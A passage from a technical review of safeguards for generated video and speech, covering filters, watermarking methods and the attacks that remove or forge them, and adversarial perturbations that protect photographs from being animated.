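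A text-to-speech service can check words more easily because it receives the exact text before it generates anything. It can run a text guard first, then transcribe the output to catch speech that differs from the request. Both checks work for flow-matching systems such as F5-TTS and for autoregressive ones, since neither depends on how the model generates sound. It is harder to check whether the speaker in the reference recording has agreed to the use of their voice, and a text guard can't do this. The service can ask the speaker to record a new phrase and compare the two voices, which is at least harder to fake than a ticked consent box.

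### Sharing, and models that users run themselves

OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to Sora's public feed than to private creations, because a clip in the feed reaches many more people. Users could report videos, profiles and messages, and human reviewers focused on the most serious harms. These checks can catch what the earlier ones missed, but they don't help a victim when someone downloads a threatening video and sends it to them in a private message.

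People who download a model can delete its request filter, skip its output check and leave out add-ons such as LVD or SafeCA. A developer can make removal harder by fine-tuning the model's weights to erase a concept. Pang and colleagues point out that this takes substantial computing and can lower quality, and most of the methods come from image models. Keeping explicit material out of the training data should protect better than erasing it afterwards, because there is less for the model to recover. Even then, a user with suitable clips can train an adapter that adds the missing concept.

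Sharing platforms can still check these videos, whichever model made them, but they don't have the prompt or any record of how the clip was made. A company that builds its own service on an open model controls both the requests and the outputs, so it can put a guard such as PerceptGuard in front of the model and a video check behind it. If PerceptGuard's misses were unrelated to what the model can generate, placing it in front of LTX-2 would reduce the benchmark's success rate from about 92% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues tested the guard and the generator separately, so the company would have to measure the combined rate itself, using attacks that PerceptGuard was not trained on.

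## Marking generated video and speech so that it can be traced

Some harmful clips will get past any set of filters, and once a user has downloaded one, the service can no longer block it. A mark in the clip can still help a platform or an investigator find out where it came from. A missing mark doesn't show that a clip is real, because some generators don't add one.

### What each kind of mark proves

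| Mark | What a positive result shows | Who can read it | How it gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | The holder of a signing key made a statement about this exact file | Anyone, with free software | Re-encoding, screen recording, or a platform that strips metadata |
| Visible logo or label | Someone put the logo there | Anyone who watches | Cropping, or painting over it |
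| Watermark added after generation | The clip passed through the marking software | Whoever has the detector | Heavy editing, or processing that rebuilds the signal |
| Watermark in the initial noise | Generation started from noise prepared with the operator's key | Whoever has the key and the generator's weights | Cropping, some compression, or rebuilding |
| Watermark in the decoder | A marked decoder produced the frames | Whoever has the matching extractor | Some resizing and rotation, or rebuilding |

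C2PA is a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The signing software computes a hash of the clip, stores it with statements about the clip, such as which tool made it, and signs this record with a private key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature. If both checks pass, that is strong evidence that the file hasn't changed since signing, but it doesn't show that the signer's statements are true.

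Metadata is easy to lose, so it makes sense to combine it with a watermark. The watermark can carry a number that points to a stored copy of the signed record, so a platform can find the record even if the metadata is gone. OpenAI put both a visible moving logo and C2PA metadata on Sora 2's videos.

### How many bits have to match

Most invisible watermarks carry a string of bits. A detector extracts a string from the clip and counts how many bits match the expected message. If an unmarked clip produces random bits, each one matches with probability one half, and the chance that at least $k$ of $L$ bits match is

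$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{L} \binom{L}{i}\, 0.5^{L}$$

An unmarked clip fully matches a 16-bit message by chance once in 65,536 clips, or about 15 times in a million. Accepting one wrong bit raises this to 259 times in a million, because 16 more strings count as a match. Longer messages can tolerate more damage. A detector for a 48-bit message can accept seven wrong bits and raise a false alarm on only about three in ten million unmarked clips.

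Tracing a clip to a user is harder than detecting a mark, because the operator compares the extracted string with many users' messages, any of which could match by chance. With 1,000 users and 16-bit messages, an unmarked clip has a 1.5% chance of exactly matching a user's message. With a million users and 48-bit messages, the operator can accept at most one wrong bit to keep the total false alarm rate below one in a million.

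A detector can also find a mark that is too damaged to read. *VIDSTAMP* (Teymoorianfard, Ma and Houmansadr, 2025) puts 768 bits in each clip. After resizing, the extractor got only 61% of them right, so a number identifying the user would contain many errors. But random bits would match that well only about once in nine billion tries.

### Hiding a message in the starting noise

An operator can prepare a generator's starting noise so that it carries a message. VideoShield, a method from 2025, does this, as do VideoMark and SIGMark. In VideoMark and SIGMark, the operator turns the message into a long sequence $c$ of plus and minus ones with a secret key, and uses it to set the signs of ordinary Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

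$$\hat\epsilon = c \cdot |\epsilon|$$

The sizes of the numbers in the generator's starting noise stay random. If their signs also look random, the noise looks ordinary and the quality of the video shouldn't suffer. In *VideoMark*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell marked videos from unmarked ones. It was right 48% of the time on new videos, no better than guessing, but a better classifier might still find a difference.

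To read the message, the operator encodes the clip into latents and runs the generator backwards to recover the noise. This process, called inversion, doesn't need the original prompt. It recovers the noise only approximately, but the code spreads each bit over many positions. At 512 by 512 pixels, each HunyuanVideo latent frame has 65,536 values, or 128 for each bit of a 512-bit message.

Inversion is slow because it runs the whole generator again. VideoMark takes 26 seconds to read the watermark in a 16-frame clip, not counting the time to find the right model. The operator also has to keep the exact weights of every model version whose clips it may need to trace.

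### What happens when frames go missing

VideoMark works with older generators that use 2D autoencoders, which compress each frame separately. Each frame carries its own message from a registered sequence, so the detector can put shuffled frames back in order. On the diffusion model ModelScope, VideoMark recovered every bit after frame swaps, insertions and deletions.

Ordinary editing did far more damage. In the same paper, cutting a quarter of the frames from the end left 99% of the bits correct, but cutting a quarter from the start left 50%, which is what guessing would give. Changing the frame rate had the same effect. After H.264 compression at a common default setting, VideoMark recovered 63% of the bits and VideoShield 99.95%. A result of 100% on swapped frames is therefore weak evidence that a mark will survive an upload to a video site.

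Removing a frame causes a further problem in recent generators, because their causal autoencoders encode frames in groups. HunyuanVideo, for example, groups frames 2 to 5, 6 to 9, and so on. If someone removes frame 3, the groups become frames 2, 4, 5 and 6, then 7 to 10. Each group now includes a frame from the next original group, so the encoder produces different latents and inversion recovers the wrong noise.

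*SIGMark* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each latent frame position its own key. The detector first looks for jumps in the motion and cuts the clip there. Within each piece, it tries different groupings of frames until two neighbouring latent frames match consecutive keys, which shows where the original groups began. It then fills the gaps with copies of nearby frames.

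The table shows the share of bits recovered correctly for each of the three methods on image-to-video clips from HunyuanVideo, a flow-matching model. Each clip had 65 frames and carried 8,192 bits.

| Method | Unaltered | 30 frames dropped | 30 frames inserted | 30 frames clipped out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoMark | 71% | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| VideoShield | 99% | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| SIGMark | 91% | 81% | 87% | 85% |

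SIGMark beats VideoShield by two or three points when frames are inserted or clipped, but VideoShield does better when frames are dropped. VideoShield also recovered 99% of the bits after video compression, compared with 84% for SIGMark. The paper calls SIGMark's loss under these frame changes negligible, even though it was 10 points. VideoMark's poor results are less surprising, because Li and colleagues designed it for 2D autoencoders and say causal ones are outside its scope.

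SIGMark's main advantage over VideoShield is search time. VideoShield stores a message and a key for every video and compares a suspect clip with all of them, so its search time grows in proportion to the number of videos the service has made. SIGMark uses one set of keys for all videos, and its extraction time stays constant. For a service that makes millions of clips, this may justify some loss of accuracy.

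### Putting the mark in the decoder

The operator can also fine-tune the decoder to add the mark, so that a separate extractor network can read a message from every frame. A second training objective keeps the picture close to the original. Both decoder methods here build on Stable Signature, an earlier method for images.

*Video Signature* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the same 48 bits in every frame and takes a majority vote. Dropping, swapping or inserting frames therefore made no measurable difference, and accuracy stayed at 99.2% on the ModelScope diffusion model and 99.9% on Stable Video Diffusion. To preserve picture quality, the method first disturbs each layer of the decoder slightly and freezes the layers where this visibly changes the output.

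VidStamp embeds a separate 48-bit message in each frame, so it can also show where someone has altered a clip. The detector labels a frame as inserted if its message matches no registered message, and as moved if it matches the message for another position. It labelled about 96% of frames correctly. The test was fairly easy, because it altered only a frame or two at a time and the inserted frames were pure noise, whereas a forger would insert realistic ones.

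The extra capacity makes VidStamp more sensitive to ordinary processing. In the paper's own tests, accuracy fell from 95% to 61% after resizing or a moderate rotation, and to 63% after a change in brightness. After cropping, it was 94%.

| Method | Where the mark goes | Bits per clip | Accuracy on unaltered clips | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VideoShield | Initial noise | 512 | 100% on ModelScope, 99.0% on Stable Video Diffusion | Inversion, 6 to 20 seconds; search grows with the number of videos |
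| VideoMark | Initial noise, 2D autoencoders only | 8,192 | 100% on ModelScope | Inversion, 26 seconds including decoding |
| SIGMark | Initial noise, causal autoencoders | 512 or 8,192 | 96% to 98% with 512 bits, 89% to 91% with 8,192, on HunyuanVideo | Inversion; constant search time |
| VidStamp | Decoder | 768 | 95.0% on Stable Video Diffusion | Fine-tuning once; no extra time per video |
| Video Signature | Decoder | 48, repeated in each frame | 99.2% on ModelScope, 99.9% on Stable Video Diffusion | Fine-tuning once; 0.005 to 0.008 seconds to read |

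These figures come from different papers, models and clip lengths, so small differences between the rows mean little. The clips had only 16 frames, except for SIGMark's.

A decoder mark is the practical choice for a first check of every uploaded video because it takes milliseconds to read. Reading a noise mark takes half a minute of computing, which is acceptable when investigating individual clips. An operator could use both, but would have to check that they don't interfere, since the studies above test each mark alone. Neither kind marks the soundtrack, which needs its own watermark.

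### Removing video marks by rebuilding the video

A watermark is a faint pattern that the viewer doesn't need, so another generator can rebuild the video from its content and motion without reproducing the pattern. In *Erase the Mark, Preserve the Motion* (October 2026), Liao, Sun and colleagues tested this idea with PoseRegen, a method that uses a flow-matching video model and follows the main subject's movements. The attacker needs the published clip, but not the key or access to the detector.

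PoseRegen was tested against eleven watermarks on 100 videos each from HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.2. It reduced the average share of correct bits to 50.5%, and no watermark stayed above 60%. An earlier method from image research had already come close, with a worst case of 61%. PoseRegen's main improvement is in video quality. It scored higher than the earlier methods on all six measures of motion and consistency, so viewers are less likely to notice the processing.

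The same study shows that noise marks can fail without any such effort. The first figure in each cell is for HunyuanVideo and the second for Wan 2.2.

| Change to the video | VideoMark | VideoShield | SIGMark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 100% |
| Blur | 58% / 99% | 98% / 99% | 70% / 96% |
| JPEG compression of frames | 50% / 54% | 90% / 95% | 50% / 80% |
| Centre crop | 51% / 51% | 50% / 52% | 50% / 51% |
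| PoseRegen | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

A plain crop reduced all three to chance level. This is a serious weakness, because people often crop videos to fit a phone screen. Some marks added after generation did much better, and TrustMark kept at least 99% of its bits. However, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that VideoShield survived cropping well. The two studies may have cropped differently, for instance by leaving the remaining picture in place or enlarging it to fill the frame. An operator needs to test the crops its users make.

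A mark may still be detectable when its bit accuracy is near 50%, the level expected by chance. After PoseRegen, 58% of one mark's bits on HunyuanVideo were still correct. In a single 100-bit string, chance alone produces 58 or more matches about 7% of the time, but the same small excess across many frames could be convincing evidence of a mark. The study reports no detection rates for whole clips.

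Stable Signature's bit accuracy ended at 43% to 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. An average that low over 100 videos would be extremely unlikely if its extractor produced independent random bits. The extractor is probably biased toward some bit values, so the formula above may give the wrong false alarm rate. The operator has to measure that rate on real unmarked clips.

Liao and colleagues expect PoseRegen to work less well when something hides the subject or the movement is hard to follow. They didn't test it on VidStamp or Video Signature, but the results for Stable Signature give little reason to expect those marks to survive.

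### AudioSeal and the marking of speech

AudioSeal is one of the best-known watermarks for speech. A neural network adds a faint signal to the finished recording, and a detector trained alongside it scores how likely each audio sample is to carry the mark. With 16,000 samples a second, these scores can show which part of a recording is marked. The watermark can also carry a 16-bit message.

Averaging the detector's scores over the whole recording, as some tests do, hides short marked passages. If someone inserts three seconds of cloned speech into a real 30-second call, even perfect per-sample scores would average only 0.1, so the operator should also look for continuous stretches of high scores.

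AudioSeal marks finished recordings, so it works with diffusion, autoregressive and hybrid generators. The robustness tests below use watermarked recordings of human speech. Their results don't depend on the type of generator, but they leave out any effects specific to synthetic voices.

### Why neural codecs and speech enhancers erase marks

MP3 and Opus discard detail that listeners barely notice, but they still approximate the original waveform, and developers train watermarks to survive them. A neural codec instead turns speech into a short sequence of tokens and generates new sound from them. Uncompressed 16-bit audio at 24,000 samples a second takes 384 kilobits per second. MP3 at 32 kilobits per second uses a twelfth of that, and the neural codec Mimi, at 1.1 kilobits per second, uses about a 350th. At that rate, the codec preserves the words and the voice but mostly loses the faint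 signal that a watermark adds.

*Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested five speech watermarks. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found AudioSeal in every recording after MP3 or Opus compression, but in 1% or fewer after four low-bitrate neural codecs. Denoising software reduced detection to 4% or less for all five marks. The paper's claim that the codecs suppressed every mark to near zero is too strong, since one mark survived three of them in 37% to 44% of recordings.

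Speech enhancers, which clean up noisy recordings, pose a similar problem. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement*, tested six watermarks on 200 recordings in September 2026. One of them, Perth, is on by default in Resemble AI's speech generator Chatterbox. Before processing, the detectors found at least 99.5% of the marks.

How well the marks survived depended on how the enhancer worked. Enhancers that filter the existing sound left an average of 98% or more of the marks detectable. Two that generate a new spectrogram, one by diffusion and one by flow matching, left 93% to 94% detectable when the input was clean. When the recording was noisy, these two had to regenerate much of the speech, and detection of four of the six marks fell to 4% or less. Enhancers that turn speech into tokens and regenerate it from them removed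 five of the six marks almost completely, even from clean recordings.

Zhong and colleagues attribute this to where the marks are placed. Voiced speech concentrates its energy in harmonics, which are multiples of the voice's pitch, and the more robust marks are placed near them because louder sounds mask the added signal. A generative enhancer regenerates exactly those regions from what it has learned about clean speech, which removes the mark along with the original harmonics.

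AlignMark was the hardest watermark to remove because it makes a stronger change that follows the structure of the speech. Spectrogram-based enhancers hardly affected it, but token-based ones reduced its detection rate to between 6.5% and 28%. This processing also changes the sound of the voice somewhat, which is a drawback for an impersonator but matters less to someone who only wants to spread a convincing recording that doesn't imitate a specific person.

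### Marks designed to survive rebuilding

One response is to put the mark into the features that codecs preserve. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) adds a 16-bit message to all eight layers of a speech codec's latent and trains the system so that the message survives another codec, EnCodec. The better of its two versions recovered 91% of the bits on average over six kinds of neural-codec processing, compared with 61% for AudioSeal. It also recovered 82% after speed changes of up to 20%, while AudioSeal's accuracy was close to chance.

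Recovering an average of 91% of the bits can still leave most messages with errors. NeuMark recovered 92% of its bits after EnCodec compression at the lowest tested bitrate, but if the errors were independent, only about one message in four would arrive intact. After WavTokenizer, a codec with very strong compression, it recovered 54%. Passing the speech through NeuMark's codec also changes the recording more than AudioSeal does.

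Another response is to choose the codecs used in training more carefully. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, November 2026) compares seven versions of the same watermark that differ only in the codec used during training. The version trained on both Mimi and SNAC, two codecs with very low bitrates, had the broadest robustness. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

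| Processing | AudioSeal | Mark trained on Mimi and SNAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 87.2% |
| Reverberation | 81.7% | 25.4% |
| EnCodec, 6 kilobits per second | 62.7% | 97.9% |
| Mimi | 1.3% | 83.6% |
| SNAC | 1.0% | 80.0% |
| NanoCodec | 0.9% | 77.2% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| Three neural codecs in a row | 1.8% | 21.9% |

The NanoCodec result is encouraging because that codec wasn't used in training the mark. Training with only EnCodec gave almost no protection against the four codecs below it in the table. But the new mark survives MP3 compression and reverberation less well than AudioSeal, so it isn't a simple replacement. It also carries no message, so it can't identify a user. In a listening test with 26 people, marked recordings sounded about as good as the originals.

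The detection rates in these speech tests, except NeuMark's, allow 1% false positives, which is too many for a large platform. A stricter threshold would lower these detection rates.

### SynthID

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-known watermark in commercial use. Google adds it to video from Veo and to audio from its music model Lyria, and in December 2025 it added a tool to the Gemini app that checks short videos for the watermark. The tool checks picture and sound separately and can show which part of the clip is marked, which helps when someone has put a generated voice over real footage. It detects only Google's watermark, so a clip with no match may still have been generated by another company's model.

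Google has said little in public about how the video and audio versions of SynthID work. None of the tests described above included SynthID, so they don't show how well it survives neural codecs, cropping or PoseRegen. The video and audio detectors aren't public, so outsiders have to test SynthID through Google's own tools. This also makes it harder for attackers to practise against the detectors.

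### Forged marks, leaked keys and open weights

Adding a watermark to a real recording can do harm, as can removing one from a generated recording. For example, a politician filmed taking a bribe could dismiss the footage as AI-generated if it carried an AI company's watermark. Anyone can copy a visible logo, and AudioSeal's marking software is public, so finding its standard mark shows only that somebody ran the software.

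Decoder marks have a similar weakness. When Huang and colleagues moved their marked decoder into Latte, a different diffusion model, the detector still found the mark in every video. They present this as a strength because one marked decoder can serve several models. But it also means the mark identifies the decoder, not the generator, so anyone who obtains the decoder could mark videos that the company's model never made.

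The noise recovered from a video with a noise mark still contains the message, so someone with the generator's weights could in principle reuse that noise for a different video without learning the key. The operator can guard against this by keeping a compact fingerprint of each clip it generates and, when a mark identifies a clip, checking whether the suspect video resembles it. A C2PA signature is harder to copy to another video because its hash won't match any other file.

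A leaked key makes forgery much easier. SIGMark's shared keys are convenient for searching, but if they leak, every video the service has marked comes under suspicion. Changing keys each month limits the damage to a month of videos, but the detector then has to try twelve sets of keys for each year of clips, which multiplies its work and its chances of a false match. For C2PA, the issuer can revoke the certificate, and trusted timestamps help separate signatures made before the leak from later ones.

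Anyone who runs a model with open weights can avoid most of these marks by starting from ordinary noise, using an unmarked decoder or skipping the step that marks the finished clip. The developer could try to train a mark into the denoising network, but users could fine-tune the network to weaken it. Marks on open models will therefore mostly help trace clips from people who don't try to avoid them. That still has some value, because many people who share generated clips aren't trying to hide where the clips came from.

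### A test protocol for an operator

1. Write down what the mark has to prove. Detecting the service's own clips, naming a user and finding edited passages need different message lengths and thresholds.
2. Collect unmarked clips that resemble what the detector will meet, including real recordings and output from rival generators. Set the threshold on one part of the collection and count false alarms on the rest. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the detector has to pass about 300,000 unmarked clips without a single false alarm.
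3. Generate about 400 marked clips at the lengths and resolutions the service sells. This keeps the margin of error within five percentage points, and the same clips can go through every test below.
4. Apply ordinary handling. For video, this means compression, resizing, several kinds of crop, trimming at both ends, changes of speed and frame rate, and screen recording. For speech, it means MP3, telephone quality, reverberation, changes of speed, neural codecs and enhancement. Uploading clips to the main sharing platforms and downloading them again tests several of these at once and shows whether C2PA metadata survives.
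5. Mix marked and unmarked material, such as a generated voice over real footage or a few generated seconds in a long recording, and check that the detector finds the right part.
6. Have a separate team try to remove the mark with current rebuilding methods. Report the detection rate for whole clips as well as bit accuracy, and have people judge the quality of what is left, because a ruined video is a poor result for the attacker.
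7. Have the same team try to put the mark on clips the service didn't make, first without the key and then with it. The second test shows whether the stored fingerprints and logs would expose a forgery after a leak.
8. Repeat the tests whenever the generator, its autoencoder or the detector changes, and keep the old versions for as long as the service may need to trace old clips.

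## Protecting photographs from being animated

Before publishing a photograph, people can add a faint perturbation that makes generators animate it badly. A watermark, by contrast, helps trace a clip after someone has made it. A platform that hosts photographs can add the perturbation for its users, and speakers can protect recordings in a similar way. The technique resembles the attacks that spoil a video for a legitimate user, except that here the owner of the input alters it.

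### Choosing the change

The owner of a photograph $x$ looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(G(x+\delta,\, y))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $y$ is a prompt someone might use with the photograph, and $D$ measures how bad the video is. The average is over prompts and starting noise. $\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on it.

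A digital photograph usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. With a limit of 8/255, each number can change by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. A change this small is hard to see in hair or leaves but may show as faint grain in a clear sky or on smooth skin. *Anti-Prompt* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit, and its similarity scores imply a typical change of about 4.5 levels.

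Other methods allow pixel changes of up to 16/255. At that limit, the protected photographs in *Anti-I2V* by Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a structural similarity of 0.80 to the originals, the lowest of the six methods compared. Vu and colleagues argue that this score exaggerates colour shifts that people barely notice. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a test with human viewers.

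Computing $D$ on finished videos would require gradients through every denoising step, so the methods below instead use a measure of the generator's internal values. Software calculates how each pixel affects this measure, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that disrupts generation, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this 50 to 1,000 times. This requires white-box access to a generator, so the photograph's owner has to guess which model, or at least what kind of model, someone will use to animate it.

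### Why protections against image editing fall short

Earlier protections were designed to stop people from editing a photograph with an image model. They perturb the photograph to distort its encoding or worsen the model's noise estimates. A video model generates many further frames, using what it has learned about how frames fit together. *Immune2V* (Long, Kara and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why image protections fail against video models. The perturbation's effect fades over the course of the clip, and the text prompt keeps guiding the generation.

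Vu and colleagues tested several protections on three open models, with the same pixel limit and number of steps for each. They used the face-recognition network ArcFace to compare faces in the videos with the face in the original photograph. The table gives the average similarity, and a lower score means better protection. AdvDM and Mist come from image research, and VGMShield was made for an early video model.

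| Protection | CogVideoX-5B (diffusion) | Open-Sora 1.2 (flow matching) | DynamiCrafter (diffusion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.721 | 0.598 | 0.528 |
| AdvDM | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.269 |
| Mist | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.262 |
| VGMShield | 0.554 | 0.500 | 0.286 |
| Anti-I2V | 0.448 | 0.461 | 0.151 |

Mist halved the similarity on DynamiCrafter, which has an older design, but reduced it by only 22% on CogVideoX and 18% on Open-Sora. CogVideoX and Open-Sora are transformers, which Vu and colleagues describe as better at retaining features and keeping frames consistent. Most current generators are also transformers, so the DynamiCrafter results are a poor guide to them.

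### Degraded, frozen and jerky videos

Researchers disagree about how protecting a photograph should affect a video generated from it. In *I2VGuard* (2025), Gui, Guo and colleagues try to degrade the video's overall quality. One part of their method damages the appearance of the frames, another disrupts the consistency between them, and a third is meant to make the protection work across models.

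Chowdhury, Bala and colleagues (2025), in *Vid-Freeze*, object that a degraded video can still show a recognisable person doing what the prompt asked for. They try to stop the motion altogether, so that the video shows nothing beyond the original photograph. In Stable Video Diffusion, where separate layers handle attention between frames, they minimise

$$L_{\text{freeze}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \big\lVert A^{(\ell)} - A_{\text{first}} \big\rVert^2$$

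Here $A^{(\ell)}$ measures how much each frame attends to every other frame in layer $\ell$, and $A_{\text{first}}$ is a pattern in which all frames attend only to the first. This target worked less well on CogVideoX, which handles space and time in the same attention layers, so the researchers reduced the attention values overall.

Vid-Freeze reduced average motion from 0.647 to 0.050 on CogVideoX-2B and from 4.096 to 0.168 on Stable Video Diffusion. With I2VGuard, motion on CogVideoX rose to 2.480. Human evaluators rated Vid-Freeze's protection 4.9 and 4.5 out of 5 on the two models, and I2VGuard's 2.9 and 3.4. But Gui and colleagues' code for I2VGuard isn't public, so Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their own version, as did Song and colleagues for their tests. The original I2VGuard might do better.

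Anti-I2V concentrates on the face. It alters the photograph so that the generator's late layers, which normally hold detailed information about the subject, resemble an early layer that holds very little. It also makes the photograph's internal features resemble those of an unrelated picture. It alters colour and coarse image structure because changes there are harder to remove than fine pixel noise.

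Anti-Prompt builds on the observation that several video models perform poorly without a text prompt. Subjects deform and frames become inconsistent with each other, even though the model still has the photograph. The perturbation imitates this failure by weakening the influence of the text and strengthening the parts of the model that use only visual information. It also pushes the photograph's encoding towards that of a black image.

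*PhaseBreak* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) aims to make the motion unstable. The method records the generator's internal features for the original photograph, swaps those from neighbouring moments in time, and looks for a perturbation that produces the rearranged sequence. Extra terms reward sudden changes of speed and direction. Without the main rearrangement term, motion acceleration still rose by 43% on Stable Video Diffusion, compared with 59% for the full method, and by 548% on DynamiCrafter, compared with 635%. The extra terms therefore seem to account for much of the increase, although a second, smaller rearrangement term remained.

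| Method | Intended effect | Models it was made on | Pixel limit | Computing per photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I2VGuard | Degraded frames and motion | CogVideoX, Stable Video Diffusion | 8/255 | 13 minutes for CogVideoX and 3 for LTX-Video, in Song and colleagues' version |
| Vid-Freeze | No motion | CogVideoX-2B, Stable Video Diffusion | 16/255 | 1,000 steps with 80 GB of graphics memory |
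| Anti-I2V | Unrecognisable face, poor video | CogVideoX-5B, Open-Sora 1.2, DynamiCrafter | 16/255 | 200 steps with 40 GB |
| Anti-Prompt | Broken subject and motion | CogVideoX-5B, LTX-Video-2B | 8/255 | 7 minutes for CogVideoX and 1.5 for LTX-Video |
| PhaseBreak | Jerky motion | Stable Video Diffusion, DynamiCrafter | 16/255 | 250 steps; time not reported |

The minutes are for one A100 graphics processor. LTX-Video uses flow matching, and the other models are of the types given earlier.

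These goals make the published comparisons hard to use. Zhang and colleagues treat more acceleration as better protection, so a perfectly frozen video would get the worst possible score. MEDUSA, a method that suppresses motion, reduced acceleration on Stable Video Diffusion by 83% and came last on that measure, although many users would prefer its result to a jerky video. In the same test, Vid-Freeze increased acceleration by 1%, so it didn't freeze the videos at all. That contradicts Chowdhury and colleagues' own results on the same model, perhaps because of differences in settings or implementation.

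PhaseBreak's scores also look noisy. On Stable Video Diffusion, acceleration rose by 39% with a pixel limit of 4/255, 15% with 8/255, 20% with 12/255 and 59% with 16/255. A higher limit permits every change that a lower one does, so a reliable optimiser should do at least as well with the higher limit.

### Whether the face stays recognisable

Song and colleagues had a multimodal model score the videos from 1 to 5 on four criteria. On CogVideoX, Anti-Prompt reduced the score for smooth, plausible motion from 4.19 to 2.91 and the score for a stable shape from 4.55 to 3.24. The score for preserving the subject fell only from 4.86 to 4.37. A score of 4 means the subject has drifted slightly but is clearly the same.

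They argue that one obvious error can make a video unsuitable for convincing misuse. This argument is good when the harm depends on people believing the video, as with a fake statement by a politician, but much weaker for harassment. A distorted sexual video of a recognisable woman can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake, so Vid-Freeze's goal makes more sense in her case.

Anti-I2V reduces identity similarity most directly, but its score of 0.448 on CogVideoX is still fairly high. Face-matching software based on ArcFace often accepts around 0.3 to 0.4 as the same person, so many of these faces would probably still match. Friends and colleagues may recognise the person at even lower similarity, because they also see the hair, clothes and setting. Anti-I2V's advantage over Mist almost disappeared on full-body clips, where similarity was 0.346 with Anti-I2V, 0.355 with Mist and 0.466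 without protection. PhaseBreak's tests don't measure identity.

In a blinded study, 30 people from the computer vision community compared videos made from an unprotected photograph, one protected with I2VGuard and one protected with Anti-Prompt. They chose the Anti-Prompt video as the worst 79% of the time. This confirms that the damage is visible, but the worst of the three videos could still be convincing.

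Song and colleagues also found that Anti-Prompt works less well when the prompt describes little movement, because there is less motion to disrupt. That could be a serious gap, since a fake of someone talking to the camera needs little movement beyond the lips and a few blinks. The models in these tests generate silent video, so the results don't show how protection affects a generator that adds a voice. Even if protection keeps a portrait still, someone could still pair it with a cloned voice to mislead people.

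### Resizing, compression and purification

Many platforms resize and compress uploaded photographs, which can accidentally weaken a perturbation. Someone who wants to animate a photograph can also process it deliberately to weaken the perturbation, which is called purification. The table gives the average of Anti-Prompt's four scores, where lower means stronger protection.

| Photograph | CogVideoX | LTX-Video |
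| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected | 4.58 | 4.13 |
| Protected | 3.25 | 3.12 |
| Protected, then cropped and enlarged | 4.05 | 3.08 |
| Protected, then compressed as JPEG | 4.01 | 2.80 |
| Protected, then purified with cleaning software | 4.00 | 3.62 |

On CogVideoX, cropping and JPEG compression each removed more than half of Anti-Prompt's effect and nearly all of its lead over I2VGuard, which scored 4.06 after cropping and 4.03 after compression. Song and colleagues argue that their settings were fairly aggressive. The crop kept 80% of the width and height, and the JPEG quality was 60.

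In the LTX-Video column, compressing the protected photographs made the videos worse than protection alone did, probably because a heavily compressed photograph is a poorer starting point. The published scores don't include unprotected photographs that went through the same processing, so some of the damage credited to the surviving protection may come from the processing.

Vid-Freeze kept working down to a JPEG quality of 65 on CogVideoX but only down to 85 on Stable Video Diffusion. The supplement to *I2VGuard* reports that the method's protection remained substantial at a JPEG quality of 60. PhaseBreak's tests don't include compression or purification.

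Anti-I2V has the best evidence of robustness. On CogVideoX, its face similarity rose only from 0.46 to 0.47 after JPEG compression and to 0.49 after the purifier that restored the face most. A version with the same objective but ordinary pixel changes rose from 0.55 to 0.57 and 0.60 respectively, so putting the changes into colour and coarse structure seems to help. The same purifier still raised Anti-I2V's video quality score from 0.56 to 0.68, so it repaired some of the other damage.

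### Generators the protection was not made for

A photograph's owner rarely knows which generator someone will use to animate it, so protection made using one model also has to work against others. Song et al. and Vu et al. both tested this. In the table below, the Anti-Prompt rows give the average score out of 5, and the Anti-I2V rows give face similarity.

| Method | Made on | Tested on | Unprotected | Protection made on the tested model | Transferred protection |
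| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Prompt | CogVideoX | LTX-Video | 4.13 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| Anti-Prompt | LTX-Video | CogVideoX | 4.58 | 3.25 | 4.15 |
| Anti-I2V | CogVideoX | Open-Sora 1.2 | 0.598 | 0.461 | 0.467 |
| Anti-I2V | CogVideoX | DynamiCrafter | 0.528 | 0.151 | 0.294 |
| Anti-I2V | CogVideoX | Wan 2.2 (5B) | 0.672 | Not reported | 0.439 |

Anti-Prompt kept about 87% of its effect when photographs protected using CogVideoX were animated with LTX-Video, but only 32% in the other direction. In the second case, the score for preserving the subject was 4.84, almost the same as without protection. Protection made on a small, fast model such as LTX-Video may therefore not work on a larger one.

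The most encouraging result is on Wan 2.2, a newer flow-matching model, where protection made using CogVideoX still reduced face similarity by 35%. On DynamiCrafter, however, Mist transferred slightly better than Anti-I2V.

PhaseBreak's transfer results are harder to interpret. Protection made on Stable Video Diffusion raised acceleration on DynamiCrafter by 29%, compared with 635% for protection made on DynamiCrafter itself. Protection made on DynamiCrafter raised acceleration on Stable Video Diffusion by 144%, more than twice the 59% for protection made on Stable Video Diffusion itself. This is another sign that the measure is unstable, although Zhang and colleagues present the results as successful transfer in both directions.

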